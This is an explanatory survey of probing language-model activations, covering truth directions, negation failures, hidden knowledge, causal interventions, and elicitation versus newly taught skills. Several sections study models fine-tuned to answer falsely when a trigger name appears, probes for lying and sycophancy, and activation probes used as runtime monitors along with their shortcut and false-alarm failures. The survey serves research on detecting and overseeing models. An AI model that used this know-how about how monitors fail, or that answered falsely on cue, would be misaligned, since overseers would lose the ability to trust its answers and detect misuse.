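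A probe may also fail on a held-out group because of the data, as with the inconsistent labels in the essay collections, or because of the representation, as with the single biographies. One way to check is to train a second probe on part of the held-out group and test it on the rest. This split must also guard against memorization, for example by keeping all of a person's questions on the same side. If the second probe does well where the first one failed, the information is probably there, and the first probe failed to transfer. If the second probe also fails, a different kind of probe is worth trying before concluding that the model lacks the information.

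### Working from the claim to the split

A researcher should begin by writing down the claim and then ask how a probe could get the same score if the claim were false. The split should remove whatever that rival explanation depends on. Suppose the claim is that a model's activation for a person's name contains the person's employer:

- The probe may have memorized employers from its training labels. Holding out people excludes this, provided that all questions about a person stay together.
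- Names may hint at employers, for instance through nationality. Holding out people doesn't help, because the same hints apply to new people. The researcher needs a text-only baseline on the same split, or invented people with random employers.
- The prompt may contain other facts from which the model can work out the employer. Prompts that contain only the name exclude this.

The same employers can appear in both the training and test sets, because the claim is about people and the probe needs examples of each company to learn which direction represents it. If the claim were instead that the activation contains a number, such as the length of a row of letters, the researcher would have to hold out some lengths, preferably in blocks of consecutive values, and use a probe that can output lengths it was not trained on.

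## Probes that judge answers true or false

The softmax probe could not output an unseen count because each answer needed its own trained weights. Another common design avoids this by giving the language model a candidate answer along with the question and training the probe to classify the candidate as true or false. Both labels occur in training even if every answer in the validation set is new. The probe computes a single score from the activation at the end of the candidate, and a higher score means the candidate is more likely to be correct.

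To count a row of 43 m's, a researcher could run Llama 3 on it five times, each time with a different candidate from 41 to 45. Suppose the probe gives these scores:

| Candidate | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −1.7 |

The probe's answer is 43, because it has the highest score. A researcher who judged the candidates one at a time would also accept 42 and 44, because their scores are above zero. Ranking is a less strict test, since the right candidate only has to score higher than the others.

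A linear probe can't itself compare the candidate with the row. Suppose the activation contained the row's length and the candidate along separate directions, but nothing about whether they match. The probe's score would then be a term for the length plus a term for the candidate. The length term is the same for all five candidates, so the probe would rank them in the same order for every row. If it ranked 43 above 44 for a row of 43, it would also do so for a row of 44. A probe that picks the right candidate for rows of many lengths must therefore be using a comparison that the model has made. A regression probe's success doesn't show that the model computed the decoded quantity, because the probe can add up quantities that the model has kept separate.

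A probe that judges answers true or false requires someone to include the right answer among the candidates, and a model may recognize 43 more easily than it can produce it. Also, if 40 is more often a correct candidate than an incorrect one in the training examples, the probe can learn to favor 40 without any counting.

### A common direction for true statements

Researchers have mostly tried this design on facts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They ran the statements through three sizes of Llama 2 and took the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each one. Their simplest probe needs no step-by-step training, because its weights are the difference between two averages:

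w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Here μ(true) is the average activation for true statements and μ(false) the average for false ones.

In the two larger models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons judged translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. Garg's text-only classifier scored at chance on the same transfer, so shared wording can't explain the probes' accuracy.

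The probes might still have been measuring how probable the text was. Across the translation statements, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that Llama 2 gave to the text. With "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.89, because the model gives the usual translation a high probability even after "does not mean". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. These probes did well on the translations but scored below chance where true statements tended to be improbable. A truth probe that works on both kinds of statement must be using something other than probability. But it may be detecting what people commonly believe, since every statement in the main datasets is uncontroversial.

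### Models that answer wrongly on cue

If a model usually answers correctly, a probe trained to detect correct answers may only be predicting what the model will say. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated the correct answer from the model's answer by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The training answers were correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a particular kind of mistake if it contained "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

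Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes. They measured how far each probe got from Bob's level of accuracy to Alice's:

(probe − Bob) / (Alice − Bob)

The "Alice" score is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The "Bob" score is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. On questions where the two characters disagree, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between these two scores.

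In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between Bob's 0.53 and Alice's 0.87. That probe uses two activations for every question, one after each possible answer.

Probes on middle layers kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. Both kinds could score well on Alice's prompts, so a researcher with only Alice's data could easily have chosen the wrong layer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose probe scored close to the best on Alice's data.

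These results are encouraging, but the models' tendency to answer falsely was fairly shallow. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which adds small corrections to the weights. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. The experiment also trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question, so it doesn't test transfer between subjects.

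### Finding errors in free answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied mistakes that models make without any special training. They had versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, then trained linear probes to detect the wrong answers.

The probes worked best when they read the activations at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the instruction-tuned Mistral, reading there instead of at the end of the response raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on math problems. Methods that used only the model's output probabilities, or asked it to check its own answer, reached at most 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on math.

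Transfer between tasks was much weaker. A probe trained on one task worked on another only if both needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise it did no better than the model's output probabilities, and sometimes worse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. That is possible, but a probe can also fail to transfer because it learned some other feature that correlated with truth in its training data.

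### Why some probes transfer and others reverse

The clearest failures involve the word "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

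Marks and Tegmark had suggested an explanation. Beijing and China are closely associated, and an activation may encode this association as well as truth. In affirmative statements the two go together, but "not" separates them. Suppose an activation has two numbers, t for truth, which is +1 or −1, and a for association, which is +2 or −2. In affirmative statements, the true average is (1, 2) and the false average is (−1, −2), so the difference between them points along (1, 2). The probe's score is then t + 2a, up to a constant factor:

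| Statement | t | a | Score, trained on affirmatives | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Beijing is in Peru | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in China | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in Peru | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements misclassifies both negated statements. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average of a is the same for true and false statements, so the probe gives a no weight and classifies all four statements correctly. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the training data improved transfer, mostly to other negated statements.

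Number comparisons follow the same pattern. A probe trained on "larger than" statements can learn to check whether the first number is bigger, which gives the wrong answer every time for "smaller than" statements. In the results Garg compiled, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got 7% of the "smaller than" statements right, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55%.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) extends the comparison to lying and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy did not work on those five, and probes trained on a dataset of "expectation inverted" lying mostly reversed true and false on them.

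| Source | Trained on | Tested on | Result | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Number comparisons in both directions | Spanish translations | Over 95% accuracy | Subject and sentence |
| Mallen and colleagues | Easy questions, correct model | Hard questions, erring model | 75% of the gap recovered | Difficulty, and the model's false answers |
| Orgad and colleagues | One task | A task needing other skills | No better than output probabilities | The skill |
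| Garg | "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 7% and 55% accuracy | The direction of the comparison |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10 | The word "not" |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | "Expectation inverted" lying | Five kinds of truth | AUROC about 0.28 | The kind of truth or lie |

Testing a probe on a new subject is therefore a weaker test than it seems. Most features that happen to correlate with truth in the training data still do so in the new subject, so a probe that relies on them can still succeed. A test that reverses one of these correlations is harder to pass, even if it uses the same cities and countries. Scores far below chance usually indicate such a reversal, while scores near chance suggest that the feature the probe learned in training doesn't apply to the test statements.

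In Llama 3.3 70B, one probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. So one direction fits them all, but because no dataset was held out, this doesn't show that the direction would fit another kind of lie. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the five kinds of truth in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in models further trained as chatbots.

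The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes a larger survey whose results appear more favorable. The user mishajw trained about 1,500 probes on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, using 18 datasets from three earlier papers, and compared each probe's accuracy on a new dataset with the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of that accuracy, and the best recovered 92.8% on average.

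This measure, unlike Mallen and colleagues', doesn't subtract the accuracy of random guessing. If the best probe on a yes-or-no dataset is 62% accurate, guessing recovers 81% of that accuracy. When a reader asked about this, mishajw replied that the reference accuracies seemed sensible, but the post doesn't list them. The results also clustered by the three source papers, each of which had its own question format, so many of the transfers were between datasets that covered different subjects in the same format.

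### Altered wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta's research group FAIR, tested whether models represent statements less clearly when their wording is altered. The researchers trained new probes on altered text and tested them on other altered text. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. They used ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

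On the original version of one set of simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. In all four model families, scores fell as the text became less predictable to the model. The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B and very slight in the smallest Gemma model. Translation also lowered the scores, even though the translated text was no less predictable to the model. Restricting the test to questions that the model answered correctly raised the scores but did not slow the decline.

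Negation hardly affected the results, so, as Haller and colleagues point out, earlier probes' failures on negated statements came from the trained probes rather than the activations. This result is consistent with the reversals in the table, because a probe retrained on negated text has a chance to learn the effect of "not".

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle, which goes a little further than the evidence. Heavy typos can remove information that any reader would need, and machine translation can change whether a statement is true. Haller and colleagues also read only the final token, and a new word order may cause the model to represent the statement's truth at a different one. Orgad and colleagues' results show that the choice of token can matter a great deal.

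### How a truth direction could arise

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model trained only to predict text learns to separate true from false statements because false statements tend to appear together. In 2,913 news articles, experts labeled about 2.1% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the next statement better by relying less on the facts it has memorized.

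Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on a one-layer transformer. Each training text names a subject and an attribute, such as a country and its capital, followed by another such pair. A proportion ρ of the texts have two correct attributes, and the rest have two random ones. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether the text is true lowers the loss on the last attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

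The uncertainty about whether a text is true is 1 bit when half the texts are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even when 99% of the texts were true, the model learned to separate true from false texts linearly. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but the separation appeared only after about 7,500.

In the simplified version of the model, the attention layer adds the attribute it has memorized for the subject and subtracts the attribute in the text. In a true text, the two match and cancel, leaving a shorter vector than in a false text, where both remain. The model then rescales all vectors to the same length, which makes the rest of a true text's vector relatively larger and the next prediction more confident. A linear probe can separate true texts from false ones only after this rescaling.

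Llama 3 8B also gave the correct answer in the next sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. This is stronger evidence for the incentive than for the mechanism, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as only one possibility. In their setup, "true" means whatever attribute the training text gives most often, so a widespread misconception would count as true. A mechanism that compares the expected word with the actual one would also give wrong results for sentences containing "not", which could explain why probes on early layers reverse.

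### Ranking answers to find hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used the ranking method from the counting example to test whether models know more facts than they express. They pair correct answers with incorrect ones and define knowledge of a fact as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score from its activations ranks the answers better than any score from its output.

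For each of about 1,700 questions, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
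| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, but it gives all six answers a probability below one half, so it would have marked them all wrong if it had judged them one at a time.

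The linear probe always ranked answers better than the output scores did across three models and four kinds of fact, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, mainly because Llama did well when asked directly whether an answer was true. Asking Llama directly therefore recovered much of what it failed to generate.

In 7.2% of cases, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge. Some of these cases may be luck, since with four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking puts a given correct answer above all of them one time in five.

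The probe also has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labeled examples and the output scores were not. Most of its training pairs matched a correct answer that the model gave by default with a wrong one sampled at random. A probe could learn from such pairs to prefer probable answers, but that preference would count against "Volvo Buses", so it can't explain the most striking cases.

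Choosing the sample the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable sample gave 22.3%. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, choosing by probe score gave 32.0%.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2, whose training text is public, to check what a model could have learned. Linear probes on the 7-billion-parameter version scored 80% and 83% on two sets of facts from that text, compared with 61% and 64% on two sets of later events. On the 32-billion-parameter version, they scored only about 51% on later events. The lower scores on later events are reassuring, because a probe that relied on the labels or the wording should do about as well on facts the model never saw. But Ye and colleagues removed every later question that any of three model sizes answered correctly even once in 11 attempts.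 They acknowledge that this leaves unusually difficult questions, which may account for part of the drop.

### Comparing probes on different models

Ranking answers to a single question keeps difficulty constant, an advantage most correctness probes lack. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, a probe that read Mistral's activations at the end of a trivia question, before the model answered, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76. Like Kirin's probes for logic questions, it may just have been detecting hard questions.

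Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for this using activations from other models. To predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's activations for the question and another on Gemma 2's. Both probes learned from the same labels, which recorded whether Llama answered correctly. Gemma's activations can show that a name is rare or a problem is long, but not whether Llama has stored a particular fact. If the probe on Llama's own activations does better, the extra accuracy should come from something specific to Llama.

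On the full test sets, three of factual questions and two of math problems, probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. But on about 80% of the factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong. A probe that detected perfectly whether Gemma knew the answer would therefore be right about Llama on about 80% of them, even if it measured neither the questions' general difficulty nor anything about Llama.

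Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, so that Gemma's correctness could no longer stand in for Llama's. On factual questions, each model's own activations now predicted its correctness better than the other model's did, closing roughly 5% of the remaining gap to perfect prediction. In a version that added a larger model to the comparison, the differences in AUROC were mostly between 0.015 and 0.034. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts. On math problems, there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

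The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret. On questions where the models disagree, any trace of Gemma's own knowledge pushes the Gemma probe toward the wrong prediction, which explains part of the gap. But this could only happen if activations carried some information specific to their model, and all three models showed the advantage. The evidence therefore supports a small amount of self-knowledge about facts. It also suggests that question-only probes get most of their accuracy from information that another model's activations contain too.

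These probes predict whether a model will answer correctly rather than identify the correct answer. Comparing probes across models would also be useful in studying hidden knowledge. If a probe on Llama ranked Gemma's candidate answers as well as a probe on Gemma did, the ranking would be poor evidence of what Gemma in particular knows.

### Probes as monitors

Some probes of this kind now have a practical use in flagging harmful requests or deception while a model is running. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that they often detect these earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that probes need little compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed, while a text monitor needs a second language model to read everything. A probe can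 also score every token and flag a problem in the middle of a response.

As of November 2026, though, practical problems still kept probes from wide adoption, according to the same paper. Legitimate security work can look much like an attack, which makes misuse hard to classify. Scoring every token is also practical only if the probe is built into the software that serves the model. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool for this. Serving software processes tokens from many users' requests together, so the tool has to match each activation to the right request. Some of its probes can stop a response, while others only monitor it. People who use the tool have to supply their own trained probes.

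High test scores can be misleading here as well. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may be relying on a shortcut rather than identifying malicious content. It also cites a case in which acting on the warnings of a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 made an AI agent less successful.

Even a monitor that doesn't rely on shortcuts can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are, so a high AUROC doesn't rule this out. Developers need to measure the false alarm rate at the threshold they will use, on ordinary traffic that wasn't used to build the probe, and check it again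 when they update the model.

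## From decodable information to knowledge the model has and uses

Suppose a probe has passed every check so far. It reads 43 from the activations for a row of 43 m's, no training example had that answer, and the text alone doesn't explain the probe's success. The model may still not use the number. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its behavior changes.

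### Properties the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) designed an experiment in which a network could not have learned to use what the probe found. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One set of training data contained only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the judgments. A second set of the same size mixed the tenses. They then trained probes, each with a hidden layer of 200 units, to tell past from present. The verbs in the test sentences did not occur in the probes' training data, so memorizing verbs could not help the probes.

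For one type of network, the probe was 82.9% accurate when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% accurate when it had been trained only on the past tense. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, which are still nearly equal and above the 50% expected from guessing.

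In an artificial version of the task, the networks had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the letter c appeared at random in half the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. The probes did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information it doesn't need.

A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so it probably has some use for tense. But a probe would decode tense about as accurately if the model had no use for it.

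### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing for use by removal. They applied the test to BERT in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final activations.
2. Remove the directions the classifier relies on. For a direction w of length 1, each activation z becomes z − (w · z)w, which has no component left along w.
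3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still gives the right word.

Removing any directions from BERT's representations can harm its performance, so a control experiment removed as many random directions as the targeted removal did. If removing the directions that encode a property does more harm than removing random ones, BERT was probably using that property.

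A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common value, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them by the final layer. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property reduced word prediction accuracy, though six cases are too few to establish much.

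The main objection is that removing one property also damages others. If another property lies along a direction u, its value after the removal is

u · z − (w · z)(u · w)

This equals the original value u · z for every activation only if u and w are at right angles. The damage grows as the method removes more directions. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to erase information about grammatical relations. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it, to 12.3%.

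*LEACE* (2023) raised this objection and introduced a method that erases linear information while changing the activations much less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the BERT experiment with both LEACE and mean projection, which removes one direction per class, found by comparing the class's average activation with the average of the rest. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after removing information about detailed parts of speech. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

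| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy, part of speech removed | Accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers, original study | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Repeated classifiers, rerun | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the rerun with repeated classifiers, random removal did more harm than targeted removal. This is weak evidence that BERT doesn't use part of speech, because removing 765 random directions from a space of 768 leaves almost nothing to predict words from. The gentler methods show more clearly that BERT does use part of speech. With them, removing it causes a drop of 23 to 29 points, so most of the original 82-point drop probably came from losing other information.

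The gentler methods could also miss nonlinear information, since they remove only linear information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) requires an intervention to change the target property completely and leave other properties alone. These aims conflict because a more powerful intervention may remove more of the target property but also do more damage to others, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out.

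### Changing the count

When the decoded information is a number, researchers can replace it instead of erasing it. Dai and Fan, whose regressions decoded unseen counts in six models, moved the last token's activation along the regression's direction until it corresponded to a different count. The models' answers stayed the same at essentially every layer tested. Transplanting the whole final-layer activation from another prompt changed the first token of the answer, even when Dai and Fan reset the value along the regression's direction to the original. By the final layer, the models carried the answer along other directions.

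Shifting the activations halfway through the network, at the positions of the counted items, changed the answer in three of the six models. A researcher who tested only the last token would have wrongly concluded that these three models do not use the decoded count.

Venkatesh disabled the late MLP that seemed to produce Llama 3.2's wrong answer, and the answer changed. This shows the MLP contributes to the error, but not that the model would have given the right count without it. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), shifting activations along a probe's directions changed the counts given by a model that describes images, although larger shifts did not always have larger effects.

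An intervention also needs a control. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) describes an attempt to change the repetition count in text-to-speech models by transplanting activations at 128 positions. Activations from an unrelated item changed the number of spoken repetitions 1.34 times as much as activations from an item with a different count. The transplant disrupted the models in general, so neither a change in repetitions nor the lack of one could show whether the models used the count.

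Truth probes face the same problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a true/false probe on Gemma 2 9B into features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Only about 12% of the probe's most important features were also among the most important for the model's output. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that were important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe relied partly on features that Gemma uses, but most of its top features had little effect on Gemma's output.

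### Steering where probes fail

A model might also use information that a probe can't read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* claims to have found this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To make one, the study averages a model's activations over 15 prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and subtracts the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding a multiple of this vector to the last token's activation in a new prompt steers the model towards the task.

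The study covered 12 tasks on six models, two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked on more than 10% of questions, but the logit lens placed the answer among its top ten tokens for fewer than 10% of questions at every layer. On the capitals task, the base version of Llama reached 88% accuracy with steering, while the logit lens found 5.6% of the answers.

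The study then trained 1,272 nonlinear probes on activations from unsteered prompts and tested them on new inputs. Of these, 591 fitted their training data, meaning they put the right answer in their top ten at least 95% of the time. On the test data, 165 still did so at least half the time, but the other 426 did so less than 10% of the time. Steering often worked on the same tasks. For past tenses in base Llama, for example, the best probe scored 5.6% and steering reached 100%.

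Most of the 426 failures are probably weak evidence about the activations. Each probe had separate trained weights for every token in the vocabulary, and on tasks such as past tenses nearly every input has its own answer. Holding out an input therefore usually held out its answer too, so the probes faced much the same problem as the softmax probe for counting. On past tenses in the base version of Mistral, the probes scored 0%, although the logit lens, which needs no training, found every answer. Probes did much better when many inputs shared an answer, as in naming the category a thing belongs to. On the instruction-tuned Gemma, the best one scored 94%, compared with 17% on a control task.

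The nonlinear probes found the answer in five of the ten cases where the logit lens had failed. Three of the remaining five concern the colors of objects. That task has only about eight possible answers, so a probe can score well just by always putting the same colors in its top ten. The control probes also scored well this way, so a top-ten score can't show whether the activations contain an object's color.

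Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. For capitals, the study counted a steered answer as right if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but counted the logit lens as right only if it identified the answer's first token immediately. Steering also adds information, because the vector specifies the task. Its success shows that the later layers can work out the answer once the task is specified, but not that the unsteered activations already contained the answer.

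Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a clearer example. They trained a 12-layer image model to count shapes on a grid with 100% accuracy. In the middle layers, linear probes could barely read the total from the activations at a shape's position. Yet copying such an activation from an image with two shapes to the same position in an image with one made the model answer 2. In the last layers, probes read the total from these positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect.

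The middle-layer activations may hold only a rough total. Huang and Chang tried to raise the answer from 1 to 4 by transplanting three of the four shapes, but the answer never reached 4. A probe for the exact number could miss information that is still good enough to raise the answer by one.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning seems to avoid these problems, because it tests what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues take the fine-tuned model's success on held-out answers as evidence that Llama 3 already had the ability.

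However, training can teach a method instead of an answer. A pupil who learns long division from 50 exercises can solve a new one with a new answer, but this doesn't show that the pupil could divide before the lesson. Holding out answers therefore rules out a lookup table but not a newly learned skill. The fine-tuning changed few weights, but it still involved between 6,250 and 25,000 updates.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison tasks, on which the prior should have little influence, show that fine-tuning doesn't help all tasks equally. But some tasks are easier to learn than others, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain on counting came from an ability Llama 3 already had.

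Several other controls would help:

- **An untrained model.** If a copy of Llama 3 with random weights learned to count new lengths from the same examples, the examples alone would be enough to teach the skill. Its failure would be less informative, because such a model can't even read the question. A better test might be to teach the real Llama 3 a cipher with an invented alphabet, which it can't have learned before. If it learned this just as quickly, quick learning would not be evidence of prior ability.
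- **Fewer examples.** Twenty examples might be enough to remind a model of the task, but they are less likely to teach it to count. Accuracy on new answers after 20, 200 and 2,000 examples would be more informative than the final score.
- **Frozen layers.** Zhang and colleagues got their best results from training single early layers, which changes the input to every later layer. Training only the last MLP would leave it nothing to work with at the answer position except what the frozen layers had already put there. That would make fine-tuning very similar to a probe.

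Recent theoretical work tries to define the difference. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls it elicitation when training makes a model more reliable at something already within its reach, and creation when training brings something new within reach. It argues that a better score alone does not show which has happened. For counting, "within reach" needs a strict test, because any model that answers with numbers up to 100 will eventually output 43 if sampled often enough. To pass, the original Llama 3 would have to output 43 more often for rows of 43 letters than for rows of 42 or 44.

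*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) measures how much information a model absorbs from its training examples. It adds up the model's loss on each example just before training on it, then subtracts the loss the finished model would have on the same number of examples. Suppose the loss on a counting task starts at 6.6 bits per example, the loss from guessing uniformly among 100 numbers, and ends at 0.6. The model has absorbed about 60 bits if the loss drops after 10 examples, and about 6,000 if it drops only after 1,000.

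A small total fits elicitation better but doesn't prove it, because a model could learn a rule as short as "write down the first letter of each word" from scratch with very little information.

### Guesses, rules of thumb and knowledge

Even a correct answer from an unaltered model may not reflect knowledge. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where she was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden.

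They sort such completions with a series of tests. An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question, and as a guess if it appears for only one. To collect answers based on rules of thumb, they ask about invented people, whom the model can't have read about, and keep the confident answers. An answer counts as exact recall if it is correct and confident, the question's wording gives no obvious clue to it, and its subject is popular enough on Wikipedia that the model has probably memorized the fact.

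Researchers had often studied how models recall facts using a set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these answers probably relied on rules of thumb and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorized the facts. Inside the models, MLPs in the middle layers mattered most for exact recall, while late MLPs at the last token were critical for guesses and rules of thumb. A subject's popularity is only a rough guide to whether a model has memorized facts about it, but these internal differences suggest that the categories reflect different ways of producing an answer.

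Philosophers have long excluded lucky guesses from knowledge. Robert Nozick argued in 1981 that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies a similar test to activations. Under this test, a model "encodes" an answer only if a linear readout gives that answer, gives the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the truth, and beats controls such as a random direction. The paper adds that encoding an answer in this sense does not amount to human-style understanding.

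In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed broader standards for treating a representation inside a language model as a belief. The representation should be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The table applies these standards and Nozick's to a model that supposedly knows that a row has 43 letters.

| Standard | What it requires here | Evidence |
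|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model is right about 43 and most other lengths | Llama 3 normally fails on most lengths, but is right about half the time with an added line in the prompt |
| More than luck | It would not say 43 for a row of 42 or 44 | Its success on multiples of ten is doubtful, since it may say 40 for 39 and 41 too |
| Coherence | It also treats the row as longer than 42, and as 44 after one more letter | Zhang and colleagues report no such test |
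| Uniformity | It counts other symbols as well as m's | Dai and Fan found a model that counted to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs |
| Use | Changing the internal count changes the answer | This worked in three of Dai and Fan's six models, which did not include Llama 3 8B |

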